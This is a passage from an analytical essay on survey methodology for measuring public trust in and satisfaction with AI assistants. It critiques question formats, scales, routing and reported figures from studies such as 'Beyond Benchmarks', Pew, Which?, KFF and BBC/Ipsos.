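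In the interleafed format, follow-up questions come straight after each filter question. In the grouped format, all the filters come first, so respondents can't learn that a yes leads to more questions until they have answered every filter. Experiments on mental health had found fewer yeses to later filters in the interleafed format, but respondents might have said no to avoid a painful subject rather than to shorten the interview. In *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed versus Grouped Format* (2011), Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues repeated the comparison with mostly harmless topics, and grouped filters still produced more yeses.

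The grouped format's extra yeses could also come from acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question says, in which case they would be false. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* (2014) by linking answers from a telephone survey in Germany to administrative records, which showed who had answered truthfully. The records strongly supported the other explanation, that people in the interleafed format learned to give false noes to later filters to avoid the follow-ups.

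Neither experiment concerned AI assistants, so the size of the effect in a trust survey is unknown, but a made-up example shows its direction. Of 1,000 respondents, 300 use Gemini, and 180 of those (60%) are satisfied. If 50 occasional users, only 20 of them satisfied, deny using it, measured usage will fall from 30% to 25% and measured satisfaction will rise from 60% to 64%. If the survey always asks about the assistants in the same order, it will miss the most users of those at the end of the list and may overstate their satisfaction the most.

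Pew uses the grouped format for household devices in its February questionnaire. It asks whether people have a thermostat, a doorbell and a vacuum before it asks whether any of these devices uses AI.

### A survey that lost people at every turn

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) compares satisfaction with seven assistants, using 388 responses to a questionnaire posted in late 2025 to technology communities, mainly on Reddit, and to professional networks. Respondents ticked every assistant they had actively used in the past six months and then got one evaluation block for each. The block covered overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, the importance of nine reasons for adopting the assistant, and its performance on six kinds of task. It also covered the user's subscription, their reaction to a price rise, whether the assistant was their first AI chatbot, how long they had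 used it, and whether they had switched from another.

Asking respondents to tick all the assistants they used before showing any follow-up questions was a good choice, because nobody could learn to avoid a block of questions by ticking fewer assistants. But each block needed about 21 answers, so the average respondent, who used 2.83 assistants, faced about 59, and someone who ticked all seven faced about 147. Only 180 of the 388 people finished the questionnaire. The researchers also discarded people who ticked assistants and then skipped every block, so the analysis leaves out the respondents whom the blocks discouraged most.

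The results for each assistant come from the second of two waves, which had 237 respondents. They ticked 481 assistants in total but rated only 378.

| Assistant | Respondents who ticked it | Respondents who rated it | Mean satisfaction (1 to 5) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 158 | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| Gemini | 113 | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Claude | 59 | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
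| DeepSeek | 58 | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Grok | 35 | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Llama | 28 | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |
| Mistral | 30 | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |

Of the respondents who ticked ChatGPT as an assistant they used, 12% didn't go on to rate it, compared with 31% for DeepSeek and 37% for Mistral. Awan and colleagues don't report the order of the rating blocks. If ChatGPT's block usually came first, fatigue would explain why the others lost more respondents.

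The researchers' main finding is that Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek are tied for the top. With so few ratings, though, the data are also consistent with Claude being about a third of a point ahead of ChatGPT or a third of a point behind. Many respondents rated several assistants, so the researchers could have gotten a more precise answer by comparing the scores that the same person gave to ChatGPT and Claude. Instead, they used tests that treat the two sets of ratings as if they came from separate people.

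Other findings depend less on these small bases. More than 80% of respondents used at least two assistants. ChatGPT's users rated its interface as the most important reason for choosing it, while DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth highest. Of the 170 open-ended answers about respondents' biggest frustration, 22% concerned made-up information and 15% concerned excessive content filtering. About 80% of the sample used AI chatbots daily, so all of these results describe enthusiasts.

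#### Changing the list halfway

The original checklist had five assistants and an "Other" box. So many people typed DeepSeek or Mistral into the box that Awan and colleagues added both to the list during fieldwork. They disclose the change and, as a check, compare the early and late halves of the responses. Both halves contained DeepSeek and Mistral users, and satisfaction with ChatGPT hardly differed between them.

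The check can't show whether the change of list affected the answers, because everyone in both halves saw the new list. The halves contain 119 and 118 people, who together make up the whole second wave of 237. The change did little harm to the satisfaction scores, because those come only from the second wave.

A second check also uses the wrong base. Awan and colleagues report that 81.4% of the 129 people who finished the second wave used AI chatbots daily, against 28.7% of the 108 who didn't finish. The second figure is 31 people divided by all 108, but most of the 108 apparently never said how often they used chatbots. Only 171 people in the wave gave complete details about themselves. If these included all 129 finishers, they included just 42 drop-outs, and 31 of 42 is 74%. Daily use would then be almost as common among the drop-outs who answered as among the finishers, and nothing is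 known about the other 66. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the long blocks drove away occasional users.

#### Starting with ChatGPT

Among ChatGPT users in the study, the 100 whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues interpret this gap as anchoring, in which people whose expectations formed on ChatGPT judge it more favorably than people who came from a competitor. They acknowledge that a single survey can't establish the cause.

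If starting with a different assistant made people harsh judges, latecomers to assistants other than ChatGPT should be harsh too. The paper doesn't report those latecomers' ratings separately, but we can calculate a minimum from its totals. Of the 45 people who rated Claude, 13 had started with it. Even if all 13 gave Claude a 5, the other 32 must have averaged at least 3.3 to produce the overall 3.80. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's latecomers averaged at least 3.6. Neither group could have been as harsh as ChatGPT's latecomers.

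The routing offers a simpler explanation. Anyone who had actively used ChatGPT in the past six months got the ChatGPT block, even if they mainly used something else. Only 12 of the 139 had switched to ChatGPT from another main assistant, so at least 27 of the 39 latecomers hadn't. Many of those 27 probably still preferred a different assistant and were rating their second choice. People who had started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left more than six months earlier never saw the block. If 20 such people had each rated it 2, the average for those who started with ChatGPT would fall from 4.16 to 3.80, and the gap from 1.34 points to 0.98.

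Anchoring may still account for part of the difference. Awan and colleagues could have narrowed down the cause by asking respondents which assistant they used most and comparing only those who named ChatGPT.

### Routes that lose fewer people

Fewer people would abandon a questionnaire like this one if each respondent evaluated only one or two assistants, chosen at random from those they had ticked. With a limit of two, nobody in *Beyond Benchmarks* would have had to give more than 42 answers in the blocks. The researcher then has to weight the ratings, because someone who ticked four assistants and rated one had only a one-in-four chance of rating that assistant. That rating should count four times as much as one from someone who ticked a single assistant. Unequal weights widen the margin of error, and the survey collects fewer ratings. To get enough ratings of less-used assistants, the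 software can select Mistral more often than ChatGPT, for example, and adjust the weights to match.

Lapsed users need their own path through the questionnaire. A researcher can ask whether people have ever used an assistant and, if so, whether they still do, then ask both current and lapsed users the satisfaction question. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT, for example, would rate it and say why they stopped. Researchers should report lapsed users' ratings separately from current users'.

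Some trust questions can go to every respondent, as long as "not sure" is an option. In June, Pew Research Center asked all 3,488 adults in a survey whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who seek support from them for loneliness, depression or stress. Between 27% and 33% chose "not sure", depending on the problem. Answers from people who have never used a chatbot reflect expectations rather than experience, but those expectations may be why they don't use one.

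A short pilot before launch would have shown Awan and colleagues that DeepSeek belonged on the list. When a list has to change during fieldwork, the researcher should treat the responses from before and after the change as two surveys and compare them.

Reporting a result as a percentage of both users and all adults takes almost no extra work. Pew does this for many of its February results, so readers can see that 86% of chatbot users, or 42% of all adults, search for information with chatbots. If Which? had printed 24% of adults beside its 47% of users, The Independent would have had the right number for a sentence about "respondents".

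## Wording the trust and satisfaction questions

Even after a survey has reached Marta and routed her to the questions for users, her answer depends on how the question is worded. She might say no to "Do you trust AI?" and yes to "Do you trust the assistant you use?" on the same evening. The answer options can also change the result, as can anything the interviewer has just shown her.

### Trust in AI tools and trust in ChatGPT

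In the September 2025 survey by Which?, 47% of users trusted AI search tools in general to a reasonable or great extent. The figures were higher when the survey asked about each tool that people had used. Between 70% and 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users trusted that tool a fair amount or a lot, and even for Meta AI the figure was 60%.

The gap could come from differences in who was asked, in the answer labels, or in whether the question was about AI tools in general or one named tool. For ChatGPT, who was asked explains little of the gap. The general question went to 2,092 people, and 47% of them (about 983) were trusting. The ChatGPT question went to the tool's 1,901 users. If all 983 trusting people were among them, they would make up 52% of that group, so the difference in who was asked can add at most five points. Gemini and Copilot had only 929 and 842 users, so the same calculation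 can't rule out a larger effect for them.

The labels could explain much more. On the general question, 35% of users chose "to some extent", and Which? didn't count them towards the 47%. Someone with moderate trust could easily pick "some extent" from one list and "a fair amount" from the other. If about seven in ten of that 35% did so, the labels alone would explain the whole gap.

Answers also depend on whether the question asks about AI tools in general or a specific one. People thinking about AI tools in general may remember a tool they gave up on or a news story about a chatbot's mistakes, while people thinking about ChatGPT remember their own use of it, and people tend to keep using tools they trust. Which? could partly test this with its existing data, because 37% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed searched with no other AI tool. Those people had the same experience in mind for both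 questions, so any difference between their answers must come from the labels or from what they had heard about other tools.

To separate the effect of the answer labels from the effect of what the question asks about, a researcher could split users at random into four groups. Two groups would answer about AI tools in general and two about the tool they use most. Within each pair, one group would get the "extent" labels and the other the "fair amount" labels. With 2,092 users, the margin of error for either effect would be about 4 points, so even an 8-point effect, a third of a 24-point gap, would show up clearly.

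A question can also be about a single answer or kind of task. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people read AI answers on political issues and agreed more readily with statements that an answer was fair or that the AI had summarised the issue well than with "I can trust this AI". People can therefore approve of an answer without trusting the AI that wrote it to the same degree.

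In a survey by Intercom, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, 54% of people said they would trust AI with simple or routine issues but not with complex ones (*Announcing ‘The 2026 AI Sentiment Report’*, 2026). If the survey had asked them only whether they trust AI for customer service, yes or no, either answer would have been partly wrong.

### One question or twelve

Psychologists often measure an attitude with a multi-item scale, a set of statements whose ratings they average, so that one misread statement matters less. Researchers who study trust in AI most often use a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as confidence in the system, and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect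 opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all twelve into one trust score.

Reliability and validity make such a score useful. A reliable scale gives similar results when nothing has changed, and answers to its items tend to rise and fall together. A valid scale measures what the researcher says it measures. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid.

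The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. For items that vary about equally, alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items are only loosely related. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.88 for an eight-item scale of trust in one's main assistant. The formula gives an average correlation of only 0.48 for that scale, so the high alpha doesn't mean the items are eight versions of the same question. Two items with the same correlation would have an alpha of 0.65.

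One item on that scale is about whether the assistant gives accurate information, and another is about whether it keeps personal data secure. A respondent who fully trusts the assistant's accuracy but doesn't trust it at all with personal data would get a middling total, which could be misread as moderate trust in both. This can happen even if the scale's alpha is high.

#### A trust item that sceptics agree with

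A more serious validity problem affects the ten-item scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 68 interviews and a survey of 934 people. The instrumental part covers how capable and consistent the tools are, and the relational part covers whether they seem caring and socially competent. Each item in the third part, transparency, begins "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and then names an improvement, such as giving sources.

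Someone who deeply distrusts chatbots because they don't give sources should agree strongly with that last item, which raises their trust score. Suppose this person gives 1 out of 5 to every instrumental and relational item and 5 to every transparency item. Their overall score, the average of the three parts, is 2.3, the same as that of a lukewarm user who averages 3, 2 and 2 on those parts.

Lai and colleagues argue that these items capture how far a person's confidence depends on explanations and sources, and many of their interviewees did describe checking sources before believing an answer. But what would make someone trust an assistant more is different from how much they trust it now. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three parts together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes, which also suggests that the transparency items measure something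 other than trust. The transparency part had the highest alpha of the three, 0.87, so it would have looked like the best part if judged on reliability alone.

#### Testing the old checklist on a chatbot

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the Jian checklist on 1,485 US residents recruited through Prolific. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and completed the checklist after each. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The good chatbot correctly answered basic questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

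On the seven trust items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 and the bad one 2.00. On the five distrust items, they averaged 2.31 and 4.81. The checklist can therefore distinguish a good chatbot from an obviously bad one. But the bad chatbot's errors were easy to spot, such as getting the colour of the sky wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that scores would drop for an assistant whose errors are as hard to spot as the one about Marta's tax deduction. The viewers also had nothing at stake, although most definitions of trust, including Lee and See's, involve some risk.

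Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether the twelve items measure one attitude or two. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, much weaker than the near-perfect negative correlation in the original study. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. The two-factor model scored 0.952 and the one-factor model 0.887 on an index of fit where 1 is perfect and the researchers wanted at least 0.95. However, they scored 0.103 and 0.157 on an index of error that the researchers wanted below 0.06, so neither model met that threshold.

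They recommend reporting trust and distrust as two separate scores. Suppose Tomas rates every trust and distrust item 6 because he trusts his assistant on filing dates but distrusts it on deductions. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all twelve gives him 4.33. A newcomer with few opinions either way, who rates the trust items 3 and the distrust items 2, gets 4.25. The single score hardly distinguishes an experienced, careful user from a beginner, but the two separate scores do.

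The two factors may also appear because the distrust items are the negative ones. Some people misread or skim negative statements, which can make these items seem to measure a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think theory and earlier research support the distinction.

#### Choosing between a scale and a single question

The newer scales for chatbots differ widely in the components of trust they measure. Lai and colleagues list eight scales from 2025 and 2026, whose components include competence, reciprocity, emotional attachment, faith, user control and the suspension of critical judgement. Scores from different scales can't be compared. Even the components of a single scale can be hard to tell apart. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so the researchers merged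 the two.

Long scales also take up respondents' time. The Jian checklist would have added twelve answers per assistant to the *Beyond Benchmarks* questionnaire, which most people already didn't finish. A shorter option is the six-item scale in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025). The paper tested it on 1,000 US respondents and dropped two items as redundant.

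A single question can still be informative if it is specific and has something to be compared with. Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, asked students in a Korean programming course how far they trusted an AI teaching assistant's answers, from 1 ("do not trust at all") to 5 ("fully trust"). The average was 3.27 before the course, 3.44 during it and 3.51 at the end. The final score is easier to interpret because the same students gave their human instructors 4.38. Their average rating of the assistant's helpfulness fell from 3.64 to 3.54 while trust rose, a difference that a survey with only one of the two questions would have missed.

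In a poll about several assistants, asking one specific trust question per assistant is probably the best use of respondents' time. A random subset of respondents can also answer a longer scale, so the researcher can check whether the single question ranks people the same way.

### Agreeing, scoring and not knowing

Many trust surveys ask people to agree or disagree with statements. This invites acquiescence, because people who are tired, polite or uninterested tend to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites psychologist Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect in human surveys is around 10%. If every statement is favourable, as on Lai and colleagues' scale, acquiescence raises every score. It also makes the items correlate, so it can raise alpha while making the scale less valid.

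The questionnaire in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, praises ChatGPT before asking respondents to rate it. It tells them that ChatGPT helps users "enhance their productivity and creativity", then asks them to rate statements such as one that ChatGPT has high professionalism and reliability. Someone who finds it reliable but not professional has no good answer. The questionnaire does include a useful check for inattentive respondents. They rate a statement that they would be upset if ChatGPT were temporarily suspended and, later, a statement that they would not be, so anyone who agrees with both is probably not reading the statements.

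Some careful respondents will miss the "not" in a reversed statement. A direct question, such as "How often, if ever, are ChatGPT's answers about tax wrong?" with options from "never" to "always", avoids both this problem and people's tendency to agree with statements.

Scores from scales with different numbers of points need to be rescaled before they are compared. Kweon and colleagues' teaching assistant scored 3.51 out of 5, and Scharowski and colleagues' good chatbot scored 4.57 out of 7. Subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the range of the scale puts the teaching assistant 63% of the way up its scale and the chatbot 60%. Rescaling doesn't correct for differences in labels, and people may find "extremely" easier or harder to choose than "fully trust".

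Researchers disagree about whether to offer a neutral option or a "don't know". *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, left out a neutral option, citing research by Krosnick and colleagues that such options encourage satisficing (answering with little thought). But without either option, people with no opinion may invent an opinion. In May 2026, KFF, a US health policy research organisation, asked 2,480 adults how confident they were that they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools. It offered no "don't know" to people who took the poll online. Only 1% of all respondents gave no answer, although 41% had said they never used AI for health information (KFF, 2026).

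When Which? asked users whether AI search tools were independent or unbiased, 30% said they were to a reasonable or great extent and 14% chose "don't know". Excluding the "don't know" answers would raise the 30% to about 35%. Offering "don't know" is safer for trust questions. Some respondents may choose it to avoid the effort of answering, but at least they won't be counted as trusting or distrusting the assistant.

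KFF did guard against another kind of satisficing, in which people always choose the first option. It labelled all four answers, from "very confident" to "not at all confident", and reversed the order for some respondents so that these people wouldn't all skew the result in the same direction.

### What respondents see before they answer

People answer survey questions with whatever is on their mind, and the survey itself can influence what that is. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) describes an online experiment that Ipsos ran for the BBC in May 2025 with 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75. Ipsos split the sample into two equal groups. One group saw an AI-written news summary, and the other also saw a note that journalists had checked the summary and found errors, with a description of the type of error. Ipsos further split each group between four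 summaries, each with a different type of error: wrong facts, opinions presented as facts, faulty sourcing, or opinions that the AI had added.

The share who rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" was 11 points higher in the group that saw the note. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The random split made the two groups otherwise alike on average, so the note most likely caused the difference.

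But the summaries contained real errors in both groups, because Ipsos had used actual answers from leading assistants. The 11-point difference therefore measures the effect of being told about an error, not of encountering one. Like Marta, readers without the note saw a wrong answer that nobody pointed out. Some of the effect may also come from the authority of journalists or from respondents guessing what the survey was about. A third group, told that journalists had found no errors, would have helped show how much.

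In an Intercom survey of more than 1,000 people, 49% initially described their overall experiences with AI as positive. Halfway through, Intercom showed everyone a short video of an AI agent resolving a real customer query, then repeated its questions. The positive share rose to 74%. Intercom's announcement doesn't mention a comparison group.

The extra 25 points show that people feel better about AI just after watching it succeed. A video of a failure would presumably have made them feel worse. Scharowski and colleagues' viewers rated the chatbot 4.57 or 2.00 on the trust items, depending on which video they saw. Respondents could also guess why a company was asking them the same questions again. The 49% is the figure to compare with other surveys and with Intercom's 40% a year earlier.

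#### Timing the answers

BBC and Ipsos combined their experiment with Binary Response Time, a method in which respondents agree or disagree with a statement while software records how long they take. Ipsos' *Determining Strength of Conviction* describes a related method that uses response times in milliseconds to judge how strongly people hold a view. A quick yes should reflect a firmer belief than a slow one.

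Raw response times would mostly show who has a fast phone or quick fingers. Ipsos (2017) therefore adjusts them for differences in devices, internet connections, motor skills and fatigue, and *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* recommends measuring each person's baseline speed. Suppose Marta normally takes 800 milliseconds to respond to a neutral statement and takes 1,000 on a trust statement, while Tomas normally takes 1,600 and takes 1,400. Marta answered the trust statement faster than Tomas, but only she hesitated relative to her usual speed.

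BBC and Ipsos describe their results as what people "instinctively" agree or disagree with, but they don't report how quick an answer had to be to count as instinctive. They also give the 11-point difference without the two percentages behind it. Readers can't tell whether the note made more people reject the statement or made people who would have rejected it anyway do so faster.

A fast answer also doesn't show what someone does. In the same survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% instinctively agreed that they would question the information in an AI summary. Both figures are self-reports, the first about what matters in principle and the second about what people expect to do, although BBC and Ipsos treat the difference as a gap between what people say and what they do. Nobody recorded whether respondents checked anything.

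#### Asking people to predict their own reaction

Answering a hypothetical question in the BBC's survey, 84% of UK adults said a factual error in an AI summary would have a major impact on their trust. The figures for other types of error ranged from 73% to 81%. The experiment produced a shift of 11 points. The two results aren't on the same scale, because trust can fall a long way without turning into rejection. Still, someone who saw only the 84% figure would expect a much larger effect.

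Part of the reason may be what political scientists call response substitution. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people asked how something changed their attitude often report the attitude itself. For example, a person who dislikes AI summaries may answer "major impact" to express the dislike.

The BBC's own figures fit this explanation. Just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, while 84% said an error would have a major impact on their trust. So at least about half of all adults said an error would have a major impact but did not say they trusted the summaries. Some of them will have had a little trust to lose, but hardly all.

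Graham and Coppock suggest asking respondents for two levels instead of asking how much their attitude changed. For example, people who have just learned of an error would say how much they trust AI summaries, then how they would have answered if they hadn't known about it. The researcher would then subtract one answer from the other. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the formats on concern about COVID after a new variant appeared. The ordinary change question showed 39% becoming more concerned, and the two-level format showed 17%. The smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but *Errata*, a later note on Graham and Coppock's paper, confirms that the change question also gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often.

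Showing the information to a random half of the sample, as Ipsos did, is better than either format when it is possible, because nobody has to imagine how they would have felt.

### Asking users to judge accuracy

Users often can't check an assistant's answers, but many still feel able to judge them. In KFF's poll, 56% of US adults were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools (14% "very" confident and 42% "somewhat" confident).

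That 56% is a share of all adults, including those who have never asked a chatbot about their health. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) gave it as the share among people who use AI for health information at least monthly. KFF reports 69% for that group and 51% for everyone else. Users may learn to spot errors, or people who think they can spot errors may be more willing to use AI.

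When KFF asked the same question about other sources, the figures were 61% for social media, 77% for family and friends, and 80% for doctors and other health care providers. Few patients can check a doctor's diagnosis, so the high figure for doctors suggests that many people were reporting how much they trust a source rather than how well they could tell when it was wrong.

Marta would say she was very confident about her tax answer. A researcher learns more by asking her about things she knows, such as whether she looked up the rule, where she looked, and whether what she found matched the answer. KFF asked similar questions of people who use social media for health advice, and 36% said they followed up with a doctor or other health professional at least most of the time.

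### Three scores and three winners

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan and colleagues summarised five-point satisfaction ratings using the mean, the top-box score and the net satisfaction score. The top-box score is the percentage who gave the highest rating. The net satisfaction score is the top-box score minus the percentage who were dissatisfied, meaning they gave a 1 or a 2.

Claude had the highest mean, ChatGPT the highest top-box score, and DeepSeek the highest net score. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of respondents shows why the top assistant differs by measure.

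| Assistant | Ratings | Gave 5 | Gave 3 or 4 | Gave 1 or 2 | Mean | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 11 (24.4%) | 28 (62.2%) | 6 (13.3%) | **3.80** | +11.1 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 38 (**27.3%**) | 75 (54.0%) | 26 (18.7%) | 3.78 | +8.6 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 7 (17.5%) | 31 (77.5%) | 2 (5.0%) | 3.78 | **+12.5** |

ChatGPT had the most enthusiastic users and also the most unhappy ones. It has the highest top-box score because that score counts only the enthusiastic users. DeepSeek had few enthusiastic users, but it does well on the net score because only two of its 40 users were dissatisfied, which leaves little to subtract. Claude comes out just ahead on the mean, which counts every rating and treats each step as equal, so moving one user from 1 to 2 raises it as much as moving another from 4 to 5.

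The scores also respond to different improvements. If a new version of an assistant moved a hundred users from 3 to 4, the mean would rise, but the top-box and net scores wouldn't change.

Each of these leads depends on one or two people's ratings. If one of Claude's 45 users had rated it one point lower, its mean would have been 3.78, the same as the other two assistants'. If one more DeepSeek user had been dissatisfied instead of neutral, its net score would have fallen to +10.0, below Claude's. A company that chose among the three scores after seeing the results could advertise any of these assistants as the winner. Researchers should therefore pick their main score before running the survey and publish how many people gave each rating, so that readers can calculate the others.

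## Listing reasons for people to tick

A company can't learn what to fix from a low satisfaction score alone, so many surveys follow the score with a list of reasons to tick, covering either why people use an assistant or what frustrates them about it. The survey writer chooses these reasons in advance, and any reason the writer forgets will barely appear in the results.

A good list of reasons starts with people answering in their own words. For *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had YouGov hold 24 in-depth interviews about searching the internet with and without AI. An open question in a larger survey costs less. In the survey behind TechRadar's *Goodbye Google?*, everyone who used AI instead of a search engine got an open question about why, and the answers fell into five themes, including saving time.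 A researcher can turn each theme into an option to tick.

Open-ended questions record only the reasons that come to mind. Marta may write that her assistant is quick, even if she also cares that it is free. A list can remind her of the price, but it can also suggest reasons she never had.

The researcher also has to choose how to present the reasons. A multi-select list shows respondents every option at once, whereas forced choice has them answer yes or no to each one in turn. The two formats usually produce different percentages, even though respondents' reasons are the same.

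### Pew's test of the two formats

*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes an experiment that Pew ran with 4,581 US adults in the summer of 2018. Pew asked about six bad experiences that people might have had themselves, and six more that they or their immediate family might have had. A random half of the sample ticked the experiences on lists, and the other half answered yes or no to each one. The yes-or-no group reported all twelve experiences at higher rates.

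| Experience | Ticked it on a list | Said yes to it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman | 36% | 52% | 16 points |
| Lost a job and struggled to find another (self or family) | 51% | 63% | 12 points |
| Filed for bankruptcy (self or family) | 27% | 37% | 10 points |
| Refused coverage by a health insurer | 13% | 19% | 6 points |
| Treated for addiction (self or family) | 28% | 32% | 4 points |
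| Asked to pay a bribe | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

Lau and Kennedy report an average gap of 8 points, although the twelve published gaps average 7.3. The experiences kept the same order, except that bankruptcy and addiction treatment, which were a point apart on the list, swapped places.

Pew had no records to check the answers against, so it couldn't confirm that the higher figures were more accurate. Lau and Kennedy argue from the subject matter that someone who has been treated for addiction may well hide it from a pollster, but hardly anyone would invent it. If people mostly err by leaving things out, the format that produces more yes answers is closer to the truth. Pew now uses forced choice in its online surveys whenever it can.

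The argument works well for addiction. It works less well for the mechanic, where the gap was widest, because whether a bill was too high is a matter of opinion and a direct question may prompt people to count any bill they grumbled about. It hardly applies to reasons for using an assistant. "I use it because the answers are good" sounds sensible, and people could easily agree with it even if answer quality played no part in their choice.

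The format also affects answers to vague statements more. In an earlier Pew experiment, from September 2017, 44% of people ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list of traits that described them well. When Pew asked about each trait separately, 78% said yes, and the statement rose from fourth place to second. Lau and Kennedy aren't sure why this gap was so large, but they note that format generally affects answers about vague attitudes more than answers about concrete events. Most reasons for liking an assistant are closer to vague attitudes than to concrete events such as bankruptcy.

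#### First and last on the list

An option's position on the list also affects how many people tick it. When Pew varied the order of a list of personal traits, 57% of people ticked whichever trait came first and 42% ticked whichever came last. Asking about the traits one at a time removed this difference. But on the list of family misfortunes, coming first added 6 or 7 points in both formats, and on a list of political traits it added almost nothing in either. Across 21 Pew surveys, the first option's average lead over the last was 3 points on tick lists and 0 points in forced choice. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the two formats covered different topics.

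The likely cause is that some people read the top of a list, tick something reasonable and move on. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) timed students at Washington State University as they answered. Students who spent no more than the average time on a tick list favoured the first three options over the last three in eight of ten questions, while slower students did so in only one. The slower students also ticked 5.6 options per question, compared with 3.7 for the quicker ones. Some of them may have taken longer because they had more to tick.

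### A question everyone should answer yes to

In 2023, YouGov asked US adults which of 12 drinks they had ever tried. Half ticked drinks on a list, and the other half answered about each drink separately. Fewer people reported having tried wine (74% against 84%), champagne (64% against 76%) and soda (87% against 96%) when they used the list. Only 93% ticked water, while 99% of those asked about it on its own said they had tried it. Since everybody has drunk water, the 7% who didn't tick it must have missed it, skipped it or decided that it didn't count as a drink.

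Younger people were the most likely to miss water on the tick list. Among adults under 30, 16% didn't tick it, compared with 4% who didn't say yes when asked about it separately. For people over 44, the figures were 2% and 0%. This matters for surveys about assistants, whose users are disproportionately young. In the Which? survey, 75% of people aged 18 to 34 searched with AI tools, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over. A tick list would therefore lose the most answers from the age group most likely to use assistants, and could make young people seem to have fewer reasons for using them than older people.

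Asking about water can reveal only missed answers, though, because a person who says yes to everything gets water right. To catch false yeses, YouGov would have needed to list a drink that doesn't exist.

The rarest answers give some idea of how common false yeses are. In another YouGov experiment, 6% said they were vegetarian when asked directly and 5% ticked it on a list. In Pew's experiment, the corresponding figures for the bribe were 6% and 4%. If a tenth of respondents had been saying yes automatically, both direct figures would have been at least 10%. So acquiescence is probably a small problem when people report facts about their own lives. It could be a bigger problem with flattering reasons such as "good answers", because it is harder for people to be definite about them.

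### The case for the tick list

Lewis and Sauro (2021) recommend tick lists to product researchers in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*. They showed US adults two lists of well-known shopping websites, one as a tick list and the other as yes-or-no items. For 201 people, the yes-or-no items were in a grid on one screen, and people selected the average website 54.1% of the time in both formats. For another 260 people, each website was a separate question, and the average was 58.5%, against 55.4% for the tick list. This gap could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 0.7-point lead for the tick list to a 6.9-point lead for the separate questions.

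Lewis and Sauro suspect that the large gaps come from asking separate questions rather than from yes-or-no answers as such. Pew asked separate questions, as did a British study that found a gap of 24 points. They also point out that a pollster can't tell which format is more accurate without outside evidence, because having to answer yes or no may make people more likely to say yes. In the grid test, 72% of respondents preferred the tick list and 13% preferred the grid.

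Lewis and Sauro's explanation partly rests on a miscalculation. They report that the tick list trailed forced choice by less than one point in the study by Smyth and colleagues, which they class as a test of grids. They divided the average number of options that students marked, 3.6 on a tick list and 4.5 in forced choice, by the 128 options in the three surveys combined. But the averages are for single questions, which had about 12 or 13 options each. Dividing by those gives a gap of about 7 points per option, nearly the same as Pew's. Lewis and Sauro's own experiment still shows that a grid can close the gap, at least for a list of four or six familiar names, but it is weaker evidence about a dozen loosely worded reasons.

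Smyth and colleagues also tested for acquiescence by adding "don't know" or "neutral" to two of the yes-or-no questions. The new option did not draw people away from yes, which it should have done if undecided students had been saying yes out of politeness. On a question about which university sports teams they followed, it drew people mostly from no.

### Which format suits a given survey

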